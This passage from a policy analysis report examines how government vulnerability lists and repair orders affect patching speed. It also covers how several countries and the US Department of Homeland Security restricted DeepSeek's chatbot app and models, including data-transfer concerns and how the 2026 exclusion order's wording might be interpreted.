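Much of that difference probably comes from the severity of the flaws rather than from the list. Nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws were rated "critical", the highest severity, compared with 30 percent of the unlisted ones, and organisations tend to fix critical flaws first. The gap is smaller among flaws of equal severity. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, and listed "high" flaws 1.8 times as fast. For "medium" flaws there was almost no difference.

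Listing seems to have made the least difference for medium-severity flaws, which counts against the idea that the listing itself persuades people. A security team already knows that a critical flaw is urgent, so the list should be most informative about flaws that attackers are using despite an unremarkable rating. Medium flaws were a minority of the 195, so the result may be imprecise. Still, it suggests that many organisations were reacting to the severity rating or to news of attacks, and would have hurried without the listing.

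The advice may become less effective as the list grows. According to CyberScoop, the 2026 data breach report from Verizon, the telecoms company, found that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The organisations also had more listed flaws to fix, which is a likely reason for the decline. The surge in flaws found with AI cannot explain the decline, because the data predate the surge, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) noted.

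Verizon's 43 days and Bitsight's 174 are not comparable. Verizon's repair data came partly from Qualys, which contributed more than a billion records, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Tenable, another security company, also contributed data (Tenable, 2026). Both sell tools that find flaws inside a customer's network, and a company that pays for such a tool is likely to repair flaws faster than the average organisation, which Bitsight observes from outside its network.

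All three companies benefit if customers believe their own repairs are too slow. Bitsight's report ends by recommending automated scanning and regular metrics, which are close to what it sells. Its more pessimistic numbers therefore call for caution, but Bitsight has less to gain from finding that federal agencies do better than its potential customers.

### The effect of being obliged

Edwards found that federal agencies fixed 63 percent more listed flaws by CISA's deadline than other organisations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6 percent on time, compared with 34.2 percent for other organisations. The order may have helped, but agencies still missed the deadline for nearly half of these most urgent flaws.

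Across all organisations, 40 percent of repairs met the deadline, weighting each flaw by how often Bitsight found it. This share is probably somewhat too low, because Bitsight learned to detect some flaws only after their deadlines had passed and so missed the organisations that had fixed them promptly. For example, Bitsight recorded no on-time repairs for one flaw in Microsoft's email server because it started looking for that flaw in September 2023, after the deadline.

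CISA's own figures show the same pattern. In 2023, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000, What Does That Mean* that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent at federal agencies, and by 31 percent at state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service. The Record reported testimony that agencies' exposure through listed flaws on internet-facing systems fell by 79 percent between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, even though the list had grown.

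The scanned volunteers are a better comparison group than Bitsight's "everyone else", because they received some of the same help as agencies:

| | Federal civilian agencies | Volunteers in CISA's scanning service | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read the list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA scans their internet-facing systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must report progress to CISA | Yes | No | No |
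| Must fix listed flaws by the deadline | Yes | No | No |

The first two groups both had scanning and information, but agencies improved more than twice as much, which suggests that the duty to repair and report had its own effect.

CISA published percentage falls without the starting levels, which weakens the comparison. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that agencies cut the share of listed flaws left open that long from 50 percent to 14 percent, a fall of 72 percent, while volunteers cut theirs from 20 percent to 13.8 percent, a fall of 31 percent. Both groups would have ended at about the same level, and agencies would have improved more only because they started with a larger backlog. CISA was also assessing its own programme and chose which figures to release.

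### What else could explain the agencies' lead

Federal agencies may have repaired flaws faster than other organisations even before they were ordered to. Edwards found that organisations with more employees repaired listed flaws faster, and federal agencies are mostly large, while the comparison group includes many small companies. The comparison group is also worldwide. A manufacturer in Brazil may never have heard of CISA's advice, so its slow repairs are weak evidence of how Americans respond to it.

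One could test this by comparing how quickly the two groups fix unlisted flaws, but Edwards did not publish that comparison. Suppose agencies fixed 30 percent of similar unlisted flaws within the same number of days and other organisations fixed 20 percent. Agencies would then have had a 10-point lead anyway, and the directive could account for only the other five of the 15 points.

State and local governments are in some respects a closer match to federal agencies, since they are also public bodies but received the list only as advice. In Bitsight's data, the government sector as a whole was among the slowest to repair listed flaws, even though it includes the faster federal agencies. Edwards inferred that state and local governments were slowing the sector down. That is consistent with the order making a difference, but many state and local governments also have smaller budgets and fewer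 security staff than a federal department.

CISA also helped agencies follow the order. It marked listed flaws on their dashboards, so staff did not have to look them up, and regularly scanned their systems. The order might have achieved less without this support, which might have achieved more than plain advice even on its own. CISA also chooses flaws with agencies in mind. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes the list as a record of what CISA observed and what federal agencies needed, rather than a fair sample of all exploited flaws. Agencies may therefore be better prepared to repair the products it covers.

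Other influences make the order look weaker than it was. Some companies in the "advice only" group had contracts that required them to follow the directive. Directive 22-01 covered agency systems hosted by outside firms, and under Directive 26-04 agencies must review their contracts so that suppliers can meet its terms. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has told suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. If a cloud company runs its government and commercial systems on the same software, it will probably not repair the government systems in three days and leave the commercial ones for months. Any such spillover improves the comparison group's performance and narrows the gap between the two groups.

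Researchers have not yet separated these influences. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of why organisations do or do not install updates, concluded that CISA's mandates must have had some impact but that there was little data to investigate it. The order seems to have had some effect beyond that of the advice, though probably less than the 63 percent in Bitsight's headline.

### Installing an update and giving up a product

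The result may not carry over to bans on foreign products, because fixing a flaw usually costs much less than replacing a product. The update is normally free, and the customer keeps the same product. CISA's third condition makes a cheap fix more likely, because it keeps flaws without a remedy off the list. A customer who gives up a product has to pay for a replacement, move data and retrain staff, and may end up with something worse.

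*I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) examined all 1,364 flaws on the list up to July 2025 from the point of view of factories and utilities. It found that the usual advice to install updates early and often was rarely feasible for industrial control systems, whose operators need workarounds instead. Large parts of the economy may therefore be unable to follow the advice promptly, even if they take it seriously.

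The advice is also easier to believe than Germany's warning about Kaspersky, which did not follow an attack or attempted attack and did not have the company's support. CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it or tried to, and the software's maker usually agrees that customers should install the update.

It is less clear whether an order would add more or less to advice when the product itself must be removed. Few people will follow advice when compliance is expensive, so an order could change more people's behavior. But agencies will have better reasons to ask for delays, and CISA would find it harder to keep refusing waivers if the only alternative were to shut down a service that people need. The FCC, for example, has had to give many carriers more time to replace their Huawei equipment.

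## DeepSeek's app outside the United States: warnings, store removals and device bans

Giving up a chatbot takes far less time and money than replacing a phone mast or an antivirus program, because people can delete a free app in a minute and install another. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within days millions of people had downloaded its app. Over the next six months, authorities in Italy, Taiwan, Australia, South Korea, Germany and the Czech Republic tried to restrict it through privacy orders, device bans, requests to app stores and warnings.

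Good daily user figures are public only for South Korea. They show that most early users had stopped using the app before the privacy regulator intervened, so its intervention explains little of the early decline.

### Privacy action in Italy and South Korea

Italy was the first to act. Its privacy regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek how they handled Italians' data. According to the regulator's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the regulator ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The law firm Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explained that the order would last until DeepSeek had fixed the problems the investigation found.

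The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians were still using the website, as datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* reported. The regulator relied on that use to show that European law applied. However, it had little power to enforce its order against a company with no office in Italy.

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a separate case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. It closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings. The case suggests that Italians could still reach the chatbot.

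South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a softer approach, recommending that DeepSeek suspend its service while addressing the privacy problems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. DeepSeek agreed and withdrew the app from Korean stores on the evening of Saturday 15 February. This stopped only new downloads. The website still worked, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025).

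The commission published its findings in April. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* reported that the app had sent users' device and network information, and everything they typed, to a cloud platform run by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. DeepSeek said it used the platform to fix security weaknesses and improve the app, but the commission saw no need to send users' text for that purpose. DeepSeek had also published its privacy policy only in Chinese and English, had not checked whether users were children, and had given users no way to keep their text out of AI training.

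DeepSeek's policy said it collected the patterns and rhythm of users' typing, which could help identify a person. The company told the commission that it had written this before deciding what to collect, had never collected this data, and had since corrected the policy.

DeepSeek also stopped sending users' text to ByteDance's platform, on 10 March according to The Asia Business Daily or 10 April according to The Express Tribune. It added an age check and a way to opt out of AI training. Downloads resumed on 28 April with a Korean-language privacy policy, which disclosed that users' data would go to three recipients in China and one in the United States. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that officials had not yet verified whether DeepSeek had deleted the text already sent to ByteDance's platform. The company had 60 days to report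 on its corrections. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

The Korean approach brought more visible changes than the Italian order, probably because it gave DeepSeek a clear way back into the app stores. The changes mainly addressed consent and disclosure. Koreans could now learn that their data went to China and refuse the transfer, but the Chinese state kept the same legal power to demand the data of those who accepted.

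### Most Korean users left before the suspension

The app-tracking service Mobile Index estimated DeepSeek's daily users and new installations in South Korea. The Korea Economic Daily's *Privacy Concerns... China's DeepSeek Usage Plummets Amid Warnings* published its figures for the first week after the peak:

| Date in 2025 | DeepSeek daily users | DeepSeek new installations | ChatGPT daily users |
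|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 191,556 | 171,257 | 605,574 |
| 29 January | 132,781 | 67,664 | not given |
| 30 January | 96,751 | not given | not given |
| 1 February | not given | 33,976 | not given |
| 3 February | not given | 23,208 | not given |
| 4 February | 74,688 | 20,452 | 739,957 |

Daily users fell by half in two days and by 61 percent in a week. The suspension was then still 11 days away.

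The Korea Economic Daily attributed the fall in new DeepSeek installations to security fears. On 4 February, South Korea's interior ministry sent a letter asking central ministries and regional governments to be careful with generative AI, and many public bodies and companies were blocking DeepSeek around that time. But new installations had already fallen 86 percent from their peak by 3 February. They fell another 12 percent on the day of the letter, not much more than the 9 percent fall the day before. Press reports about privacy may have discouraged people earlier, but the decline did not speed up sharply when the ministry acted.

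The peak also came during the Lunar New Year holiday, when people had time to try an app that was getting heavy news coverage. Many probably asked it a few questions and never returned. The ministry's letter named ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek, yet ChatGPT's use was rising. If official caution affected Koreans' choices, they seem to have taken it as a warning about a Chinese company, with little bearing on AI chatbots in general.

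The suspension made downloads unavailable for about 72 days. If Koreans had kept installing the app at the 4 February rate, they would have added nearly 1.5 million installations in that time. If the rate had halved every week from 4 February, a slower decline than the one earlier that month, they would have added only about 73,000. The number of installations the suspension prevented could lie anywhere between these estimates, and some people who could not install the app will have used the website.

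The start of the working week may explain a rise in ChatGPT use that some coverage attributed to DeepSeek's suspension. The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* reported that ChatGPT's daily users rose from 760,766 on 16 February to 829,459 on 17 February, which it called the day of the download ban. Those days were a Sunday and a Monday, and people use a work tool more on weekdays. DeepSeek had also left the stores on Saturday evening, so the Sunday figure does not predate the suspension. Existing DeepSeek users could still use the app, and there had been only about 75,000 of them a day on 4 February, barely more than the number of users ChatGPT gained between that Sunday and Monday.

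ChatGPT's much larger gains that spring came instead from a new image generator that could imitate the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. ChatGPT's monthly Korean users doubled from 5.1 million in March to 10.7 million in April after OpenAI added the feature, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Is ChatGPT's Growth Slowing in Korea?* By July 2026 ChatGPT had 16.46 million monthly users, according to The Korea Times' *Google surpasses Naver in monthly active users in Korea for 1st time* (2026).

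Use of DeepSeek in South Korea did not recover after the app returned to the stores. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found minimal use there in the second half of 2025, months after downloads had resumed. Microsoft attributed this to South Koreans already having other services that met their needs. Microsoft sells competing AI products, so it has an interest in that explanation, but ChatGPT's growth supports it.

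### Berlin asks Apple and Google to remove the app

Germany's attempt to stop downloads began on 6 May 2025, when the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. European law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if the data remains protected to a similar standard. The EU has not recognised China's protections as adequate, and the commissioner found DeepSeek's evidence of its own safeguards unconvincing.

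DeepSeek did not comply. The company has no establishment in the EU, which would have made a fine hard to collect, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google. She did this under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to a platform. The platform must review the report but can decide to leave the content up.

Both companies left the app in their stores. According to Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025), Google said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not answered the regulator when the article appeared. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, records that both eventually refused. The authority planned to complain through the companies' own appeal procedures and, if that failed, might go to an outside dispute settlement body. By early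 December 2026, no removal or ruling had become public.

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis argued that the commissioner had used the wrong tool and probably named the wrong violation. His article, summarised in Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, points out that EU guidelines do not count it as a "transfer" when a foreign company collects data directly from users in Europe. TikTok's case in Ireland was different because staff in China could access data from TikTok's European company. Christakis accepted that DeepSeek might be breaking other privacy rules. He recommended a formal order under Article 9 of the same act, which would bind the platforms and which they could challenge in court.

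His procedural point is persuasive, because Apple and Google had to judge a disputed question of privacy law without a court ruling and faced no immediate penalty for refusing. Five months earlier, both companies had removed TikTok from their American stores under threat of very large fines. A regulator that relies on app stores to enforce its decisions therefore needs the power to impose heavy penalties on stores that refuse.

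### Device bans in Taiwan and Australia

Taiwan and Australia, by contrast, restricted people who already had to follow government instructions. On 31 January 2025 Taiwan's digital ministry told public bodies not to use DeepSeek, and the premier confirmed the ban a few days later. The ban extends beyond central and local government to public schools, state-owned companies, critical infrastructure and government-funded foundations.

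Taiwan could act quickly because it already had rules against products that endanger national cybersecurity. Under those rules, a public body that needs a barred product and has no alternative can seek special approval, but it must then register the product and keep it off official networks. Taiwan also had a general policy against Chinese technology in public bodies, so officials could not comply by switching to another Chinese chatbot.

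Stephanie Foster, the home affairs secretary who also signed the Kaspersky order later that month, issued Australia's order on 4 February. Federal bodies had to find and remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices, prevent anyone from reinstalling them, and report to her department when they had finished. The order did not apply to government-owned corporations such as Australia Post or the public broadcaster ABC. Several states adopted similar bans within days, although the federal order did not bind them.

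Unlike Taiwan's broader rules, the Australian order named only DeepSeek. An Australian official could have switched to another Chinese chatbot and kept sending text to China without breaking the order.

Both governments acted when DeepSeek's app had been popular for only about two weeks, and few officials could have come to depend on it by then. By contrast, American carriers had used Huawei equipment for years before they had to remove it, and TikTok already had a huge audience when Western governments banned it from work phones. Acting this early causes little disruption and makes compliance easier, but it leaves officials with little evidence of how the product behaves. In early February 2025, they had to rely mainly on DeepSeek's privacy policy and on what Chinese law could force the company to do.

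Neither ban provides much evidence about national use, because most people in both countries could keep the app on their own phones. Published figures do not show how many devices had DeepSeek installed before the bans or how many still had it afterwards.

In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau also advised the general public to be careful with five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao, because of the personal data they collected and the political slant of their answers. Anyone who had switched from DeepSeek to one of the other four therefore had reason to reconsider.

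### A Czech warning with legal force

On 10 July 2025 the Czech cyber agency (NÚKIB) published a warning about DeepSeek's apps, website and programming interface. It gave three main reasons: DeepSeek did not protect data well enough in transit or in storage, it collected kinds of data that could identify users if enough accumulated, and it was fully subject to Chinese law and politics. The agency rated the threat as "high", meaning likely or very likely.

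For most Czechs the warning was ordinary advice, but under the country's cybersecurity law it has legal consequences for regulated organisations, such as power companies, hospitals and operators of important state systems. These organisations have to assess risks by considering how likely a threat is, how vulnerable they are to it and how much damage it could do. The agency has already rated the likelihood for DeepSeek, so they must add it to their assessment at that level and take suitable precautions if the overall risk is too great.

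Organisations can still choose their precautions. A hospital might block DeepSeek on every computer, while a research department with no sensitive data might allow it on one isolated machine and record its reasons. The agency can inspect these decisions and penalise organisations that ignore their duties. A Czech warning is therefore more binding than Germany's advice about Kaspersky but less binding than a removal order. The agency had already issued such warnings about Huawei and ZTE in 2018 and TikTok in 2023.

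The government immediately acted on the agency's findings and banned DeepSeek's products throughout the state administration. The warning's effect is hard to isolate because ministries had to stop using DeepSeek whatever their own risk assessments concluded. It could be measured separately only in regulated organisations outside the state administration, and no before-and-after figures for them are public.

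Unlike a uniform ban, the Czech method concentrates effort where a leak would do the most damage. But it relies on each organisation to judge its own vulnerability, and an organisation that finds DeepSeek useful has a reason to rate that vulnerability as low.

### Countries that left the app alone

Downloads of DeepSeek fell steeply even in China, where the government did not restrict the app. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* reported, citing the analytics firm QuestMobile, that average monthly downloads there fell 72 percent, from about 81 million in the first quarter of 2025 to about 23 million.

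But the number of users did not fall at the same rate. KrASIA's *DeepSeek chatbot loses ground in China* (2025) reported that the number of Chinese users fell only 9 percent in the second quarter. Downloads drop once most interested people have the app, so a fall in downloads after a ban is weak evidence of how many people stopped using it. South Korea's 61 percent fall in daily users is better evidence, although it is measured from a one-day peak, and quarterly data would smooth out a similar spike in China.

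Worldwide figures also suggest that interest in DeepSeek lasted, although it faded quickly in South Korea. The World Bank paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) estimated that the DeepSeek website received more than 300 million visits in May 2025, making it the second most visited AI chatbot after ChatGPT. High-income countries, which include most of those that had restricted the app, provided 44 percent of the site's traffic in April.

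By late 2025, DeepSeek's market share was highest where American services were restricted or hard to get. Microsoft estimated it at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. DeepSeek also spread because it was the default chatbot on many widely sold phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026).

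Unlike South Korea, Israel did not suspend downloads, but Microsoft found minimal use in both countries and gave the same reason, that people already had good alternatives. This suggests that DeepSeek would probably have struggled in South Korea even without the country's measures, though a single comparison cannot prove that they made no difference.

The evidence is thinner for the other countries. Microsoft found low use across Europe but gave exact shares only for the four countries where DeepSeek was strongest, so researchers cannot use its figures to compare Italy or the Czech Republic with neighbours that took no action. VPNs can also distort national web traffic figures, though Liu and colleagues consider this less serious in large markets. A fall in Italian visits after the block might therefore overstate how many people stopped using DeepSeek.

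### The model stayed available

These measures mainly targeted DeepSeek's hosted service. The company had also published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them. The Italian order bound the two DeepSeek companies but did not prevent an Italian firm from running R1 on its own server. Korean developers could still download the model after South Korea's app stores removed the app.

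The privacy regulators objected to DeepSeek sending people's data to China, which a local copy does not need to do, so local copies were not really a loophole for them. The Czech agency explicitly exempted DeepSeek's open models if their code was available for review and they ran locally without contacting the company's servers. Running a model locally does not remove any slant or hidden behaviour in its weights.

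Some companies also distinguished between DeepSeek's app and its model. Microsoft banned its employees from using the app but began offering R1 to customers on its cloud platform on 29 January 2025, the day before Italy issued its order. Counts of DeepSeek's app users and website visitors leave out people who use the model through such a service, so a country where the app has almost disappeared may still make considerable use of the model.

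## The US government's exclusion of DeepSeek

In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed an order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. Most measures abroad targeted DeepSeek's own app and website. The American order also covers products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's models, even if they never contact a Chinese server. DHS did not define how much of DeepSeek's work a product must contain to be covered, and it named no other Chinese developer.

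### Separate bans in 2025

The first American bans came from individual agencies. On 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1, the Navy told its personnel by email not to use DeepSeek for work or personal use. Bloomberg reported a week later that Defense Department employees had connected to DeepSeek's Chinese servers from work computers for at least two days before the department began blocking access. NASA also blocked DeepSeek around the end of January, and Commerce Department bureaus told their staff in March not to use it on government equipment.

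On 31 January, Texas became the first state to ban DeepSeek from official devices, in an order that also covered RedNote. New York and Virginia followed on 10 and 11 February with orders that, like Australia's, did not cover other Chinese chatbots. Kansas went further in April by passing a law against AI platforms from several hostile countries.

Members of Congress proposed banning DeepSeek from federal devices in February 2025, in a bill modelled on the TikTok act, but it did not pass. Congress first restricted DeepSeek in defence, through Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025. The section requires the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. It also covers AI from certain blacklisted companies from China and other hostile countries, and it bars contractors from using any of this AI in their work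 for the department.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

The No Adversarial AI Act, a broader bill pending since June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over 'threat'* (2025). EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies* reports that the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which recommends FASCSA orders, would publish a list of banned models and update it every 180 days. The bill includes exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*.

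A public list would show suppliers which models to avoid, and it could cover DeepSeek's competitors without a separate legal case against each one. But if the council listed individual models, a new one could stay off the list for up to six months. Listing developers instead would avoid that delay, though a developer could still publish a model through another company.

The bill had not passed when DHS announced its DeepSeek order. Representative John Moolenaar, who introduced the bill in the House, welcomed the order in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), from the Select Committee on the CCP. He said his bill would build on the order "by banning all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems".

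### How FASCSA works

FASCSA already let DHS exclude a single company without a new law. The process starts with the council, whose members come from several departments and intelligence bodies. If the council decides a supplier is too risky, it must notify the supplier, explain the criteria it used and share as much of its information as national security allows. The supplier then has 30 days to reply. The notice stays confidential until an official issues an order, so the public would not normally learn that a case is under way.

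The council only makes a recommendation. The secretary of homeland security decides for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the Defense Department and national security systems, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence issued the first public order under the act in September 2025, against the Swiss software company Acronis.

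This division of powers explains the exemptions in the DeepSeek order. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order does not apply to civilian agencies' national security systems or to systems that hold a specially restricted class of intelligence. These are some of the government's most sensitive systems, but other officials are responsible for them. Bot Mutiny also cited a TechCrunch report that a December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek on national security systems used for intelligence.

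### What Order 2026-01 requires

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which requires agencies to immediately stop buying products and services from DeepSeek and its affiliates. The exclusion extends to approved product lists, service providers' equipment lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove existing DeepSeek products, including third-party products built with DeepSeek's models, or ask for an exception.

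The DeepSeek order's requirement to act "immediately" is stricter than the Kaspersky directive, which gave agencies 90 days to begin removing the company's software. But unlike the directive, the published terms of the DeepSeek order set no timetable for searches and progress reports, which will make it harder to tell whether agencies have complied.

Until agencies have removed DeepSeek entirely, DHS encourages them to monitor network traffic, keep fuller logs, tighten controls on outgoing data and flag unusual activity. These steps could reveal a forgotten copy of the app, but probably not a DeepSeek model running on an American server.

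Agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to request an exception. Each request must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function or a national interest, and suggest other ways to reduce the risk. CISA approves or rejects each request in writing.

The order's release date is 24 July, but DHS published it in the Federal Register on 20 October, 88 days later. If the 60 days ran from release, the window closed on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order; if they ran from publication, it stays open until 19 December. Bot Mutiny pointed out that the notice does not settle which date starts the 60 days. The date Mullin acted is also in some doubt, since Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dated his letter to 26 June. Johnson also described the 60 days differently, as the notice an agency must give before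 it needs an exception.

The delay probably mattered more to suppliers than to agencies. DHS could send the order directly to agencies in July, and they could then ask for exceptions. But a software company that had built a product on a DeepSeek model may not have known until after the deadline that its customer needed an exception.

Researchers inside government also appear to need exceptions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the civilian Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government and cannot test DeepSeek's without running them. The No Adversarial AI Act itself provides for research, whereas the order leaves exceptions to CISA. An exception for CAISI should be easy to justify, but a ban that does not provide for research can obstruct that research, as when Texas professors could no longer study TikTok on university equipment.

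### The risks DHS gave and the evidence it kept back

Mullin's reasons mainly concerned the data that DeepSeek's own service sends to China. DHS also warned that DeepSeek can "digitally fingerprint" users by recognising a device from its particular combination of settings. Johnson observed that some of these privacy concerns could apply to American chatbots too, because they all collect what people type.

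DHS gave much less evidence against the models themselves. It wrote that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cited research that had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The security company NowSecure published that research in February 2025, more than a year before Mullin signed the order. An app's flaws also do not carry over to a copy of the model that a company downloads and runs with its own software.

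The order's footnotes cite public documents, including DeepSeek's privacy policy and a House committee report. DHS said it had also reviewed the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", but it did not publish either with the order. The unpublished evidence could be much stronger than what DHS cited, or it could consist largely of the same public reports.

The recommendation should also explain why the council rejected less intrusive measures, as FASCSA requires. An obvious alternative would have been to block DeepSeek's servers but allow isolated copies of its models, as the Czech cyber agency does. The council could reasonably have objected that an agency would have to check every copy and might gain little when American models are available. The public cannot see whether it did.

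### What contractors have to do

Woollacott reported that the ban also covers contractors and subcontractors that serve federal agencies. FASCSA orders apply to them through a clause that the government began adding to contracts in December 2023. The clause bars a contractor from supplying an excluded product or using one to perform the contract. It is narrower than Part B of Section 889, the Huawei rule, under which a company could lose federal work over equipment it used for other purposes. An engineering firm could therefore let its marketing staff use DeepSeek, as long as nobody used it on the firm's federal projects.

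The clause requires contractors to check the government's contracting website for new orders at least every three months. A contractor that last checked on 19 October, the day before publication, might not see the order until 19 January 2027, assuming the order appeared there with the notice. If a contractor finds a relevant order, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used the product. If it has, it must report this within three business days and explain its response within ten more. It must also pass these duties on to its subcontractors.

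As with Huawei equipment, this inquiry does not require an audit, an approach that suits products with a name and a serial number better than language models. Suppose, hypothetically, that agencies use 20 products containing a DeepSeek model, but the suppliers of only 12 know it. Those suppliers could report the 12 products and the agencies could remove them, but the other eight would remain even though every supplier and agency had followed the rules.

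The House Homeland Security Committee said in its November 2026 report that suppliers may not know the origin of a model in their products, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committee added that replacing such models can take months.

### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

Agencies must remove DeepSeek's own products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". DHS did not define this phrase. In software, an implementation usually means a working version of a design, so "DeepSeek implementations" could mean running copies of DeepSeek's models. But "developed using" could also cover a product that was built with help from those models and no longer contains them. Woollacott took the broader view, describing the ban as covering any technology built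 with the aid of the company's models.

The table shows how different products might fare. The last column is an interpretation, because neither DHS nor a court has ruled on these cases.

| Product | Sends text to DeepSeek? | What it contains from DeepSeek | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app, or a tool connected to its hosted service | Yes | The model and the service | Yes |
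| DeepSeek's weights on an American server | No | The whole model | Almost certainly |
| An American product fine-tuned from those weights | No | An altered copy of the model | Very probably |
| An American company's model trained on DeepSeek's answers | No | Patterns learned from the answers | Unclear |
| A payroll program written with DeepSeek's help | No | Possibly some lines of code | Only on the broadest reading |

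The app is the easiest case because all of DHS's main concerns apply to it. Running an unchanged copy of the weights on an American server avoids the data risk, but the copy is still a DeepSeek product, and the order contains no exception based on where a model runs.

In February 2025 the American company Perplexity fine-tuned R1, meaning it trained the model further, to reduce Chinese censorship in its answers. It published the result as R1 1776, but most of the model's knowledge still came from DeepSeek. A product of this kind should count as developed using a DeepSeek implementation, because otherwise a supplier could escape the order by making a few changes and renaming the file.

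Models trained on DeepSeek's answers are harder to classify. In a process known as distillation, a company can ask DeepSeek thousands of questions and train a different model on the replies. The new model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, but it may have learned some of DeepSeek's habits, including a slant on political subjects, so there is a security argument for excluding it as well. Deliberate distillation is hard to prove, however, because DeepSeek's answers are now all over the internet, and a company that trains a model on web pages will pick some up by accident. If any amount of this text counted, agencies might have to remove most recent American models too.

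DeepSeek's own use of distillation further complicates the order. When it released R1, DeepSeek also published smaller models made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. Agencies have to remove all of these because they are DeepSeek products, even the ones based on Llama, an American model. But agencies may keep the original Qwen model, which came entirely from another Chinese company.

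Read literally, "developed using" would cover a payroll program if a programmer had asked DeepSeek to fix a small error in it two years ago, even if the finished program has no connection to DeepSeek now. The code could contain a security flaw, but any programmer or AI model can introduce one, and an agency would find it by inspecting the code. Searching the history of every program would be expensive and would probably reveal little.

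A workable definition would cover products that run DeepSeek's weights, altered or not, and would require suppliers to disclose any deliberate distillation from its models. Agencies could then judge the distilled products case by case. The definition would still depend on suppliers answering honestly, but they would know what they were being asked. Under the current wording, a cautious company may drop products the order was not meant to cover, while a less careful one may decide that its renamed DeepSeek model does not count.

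### How much could the order change?

The order is unlikely to reduce use of DeepSeek much, because civilian agencies may have used it little before. There is little public evidence that they were using it, and several had already blocked it. Johnson noted that agencies had previously made that choice for themselves. The best-known federal use was from Defense Department computers, which connected to DeepSeek for at least two days in January 2025, but the order does not cover that department.

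In February 2026, President Trump told agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, but gave the Defense Department and others that relied on them six months to phase them out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. DHS gave agencies no general phase-out period for DeepSeek, which suggests that it did not expect many of them to miss it.

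The order could still matter in agencies that had no rule of their own, and it applies the same rule to new purchases everywhere. Its largest effect may be on software that agencies buy for other purposes. An official who would never open DeepSeek's app might use a document search tool without knowing that its supplier chose a DeepSeek model because it was cheap. Agencies may struggle to identify such tools, as Udinmwen predicted.

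Even full compliance with the DeepSeek order would leave other Chinese models in place. In September 2026 Reuters reported that a US government website was running Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The order, which Mullin had signed weeks earlier, does not name Alibaba, so it did not require the site to remove Qwen. An agency that replaced DeepSeek with Qwen would comply with the order but face much the same risk.

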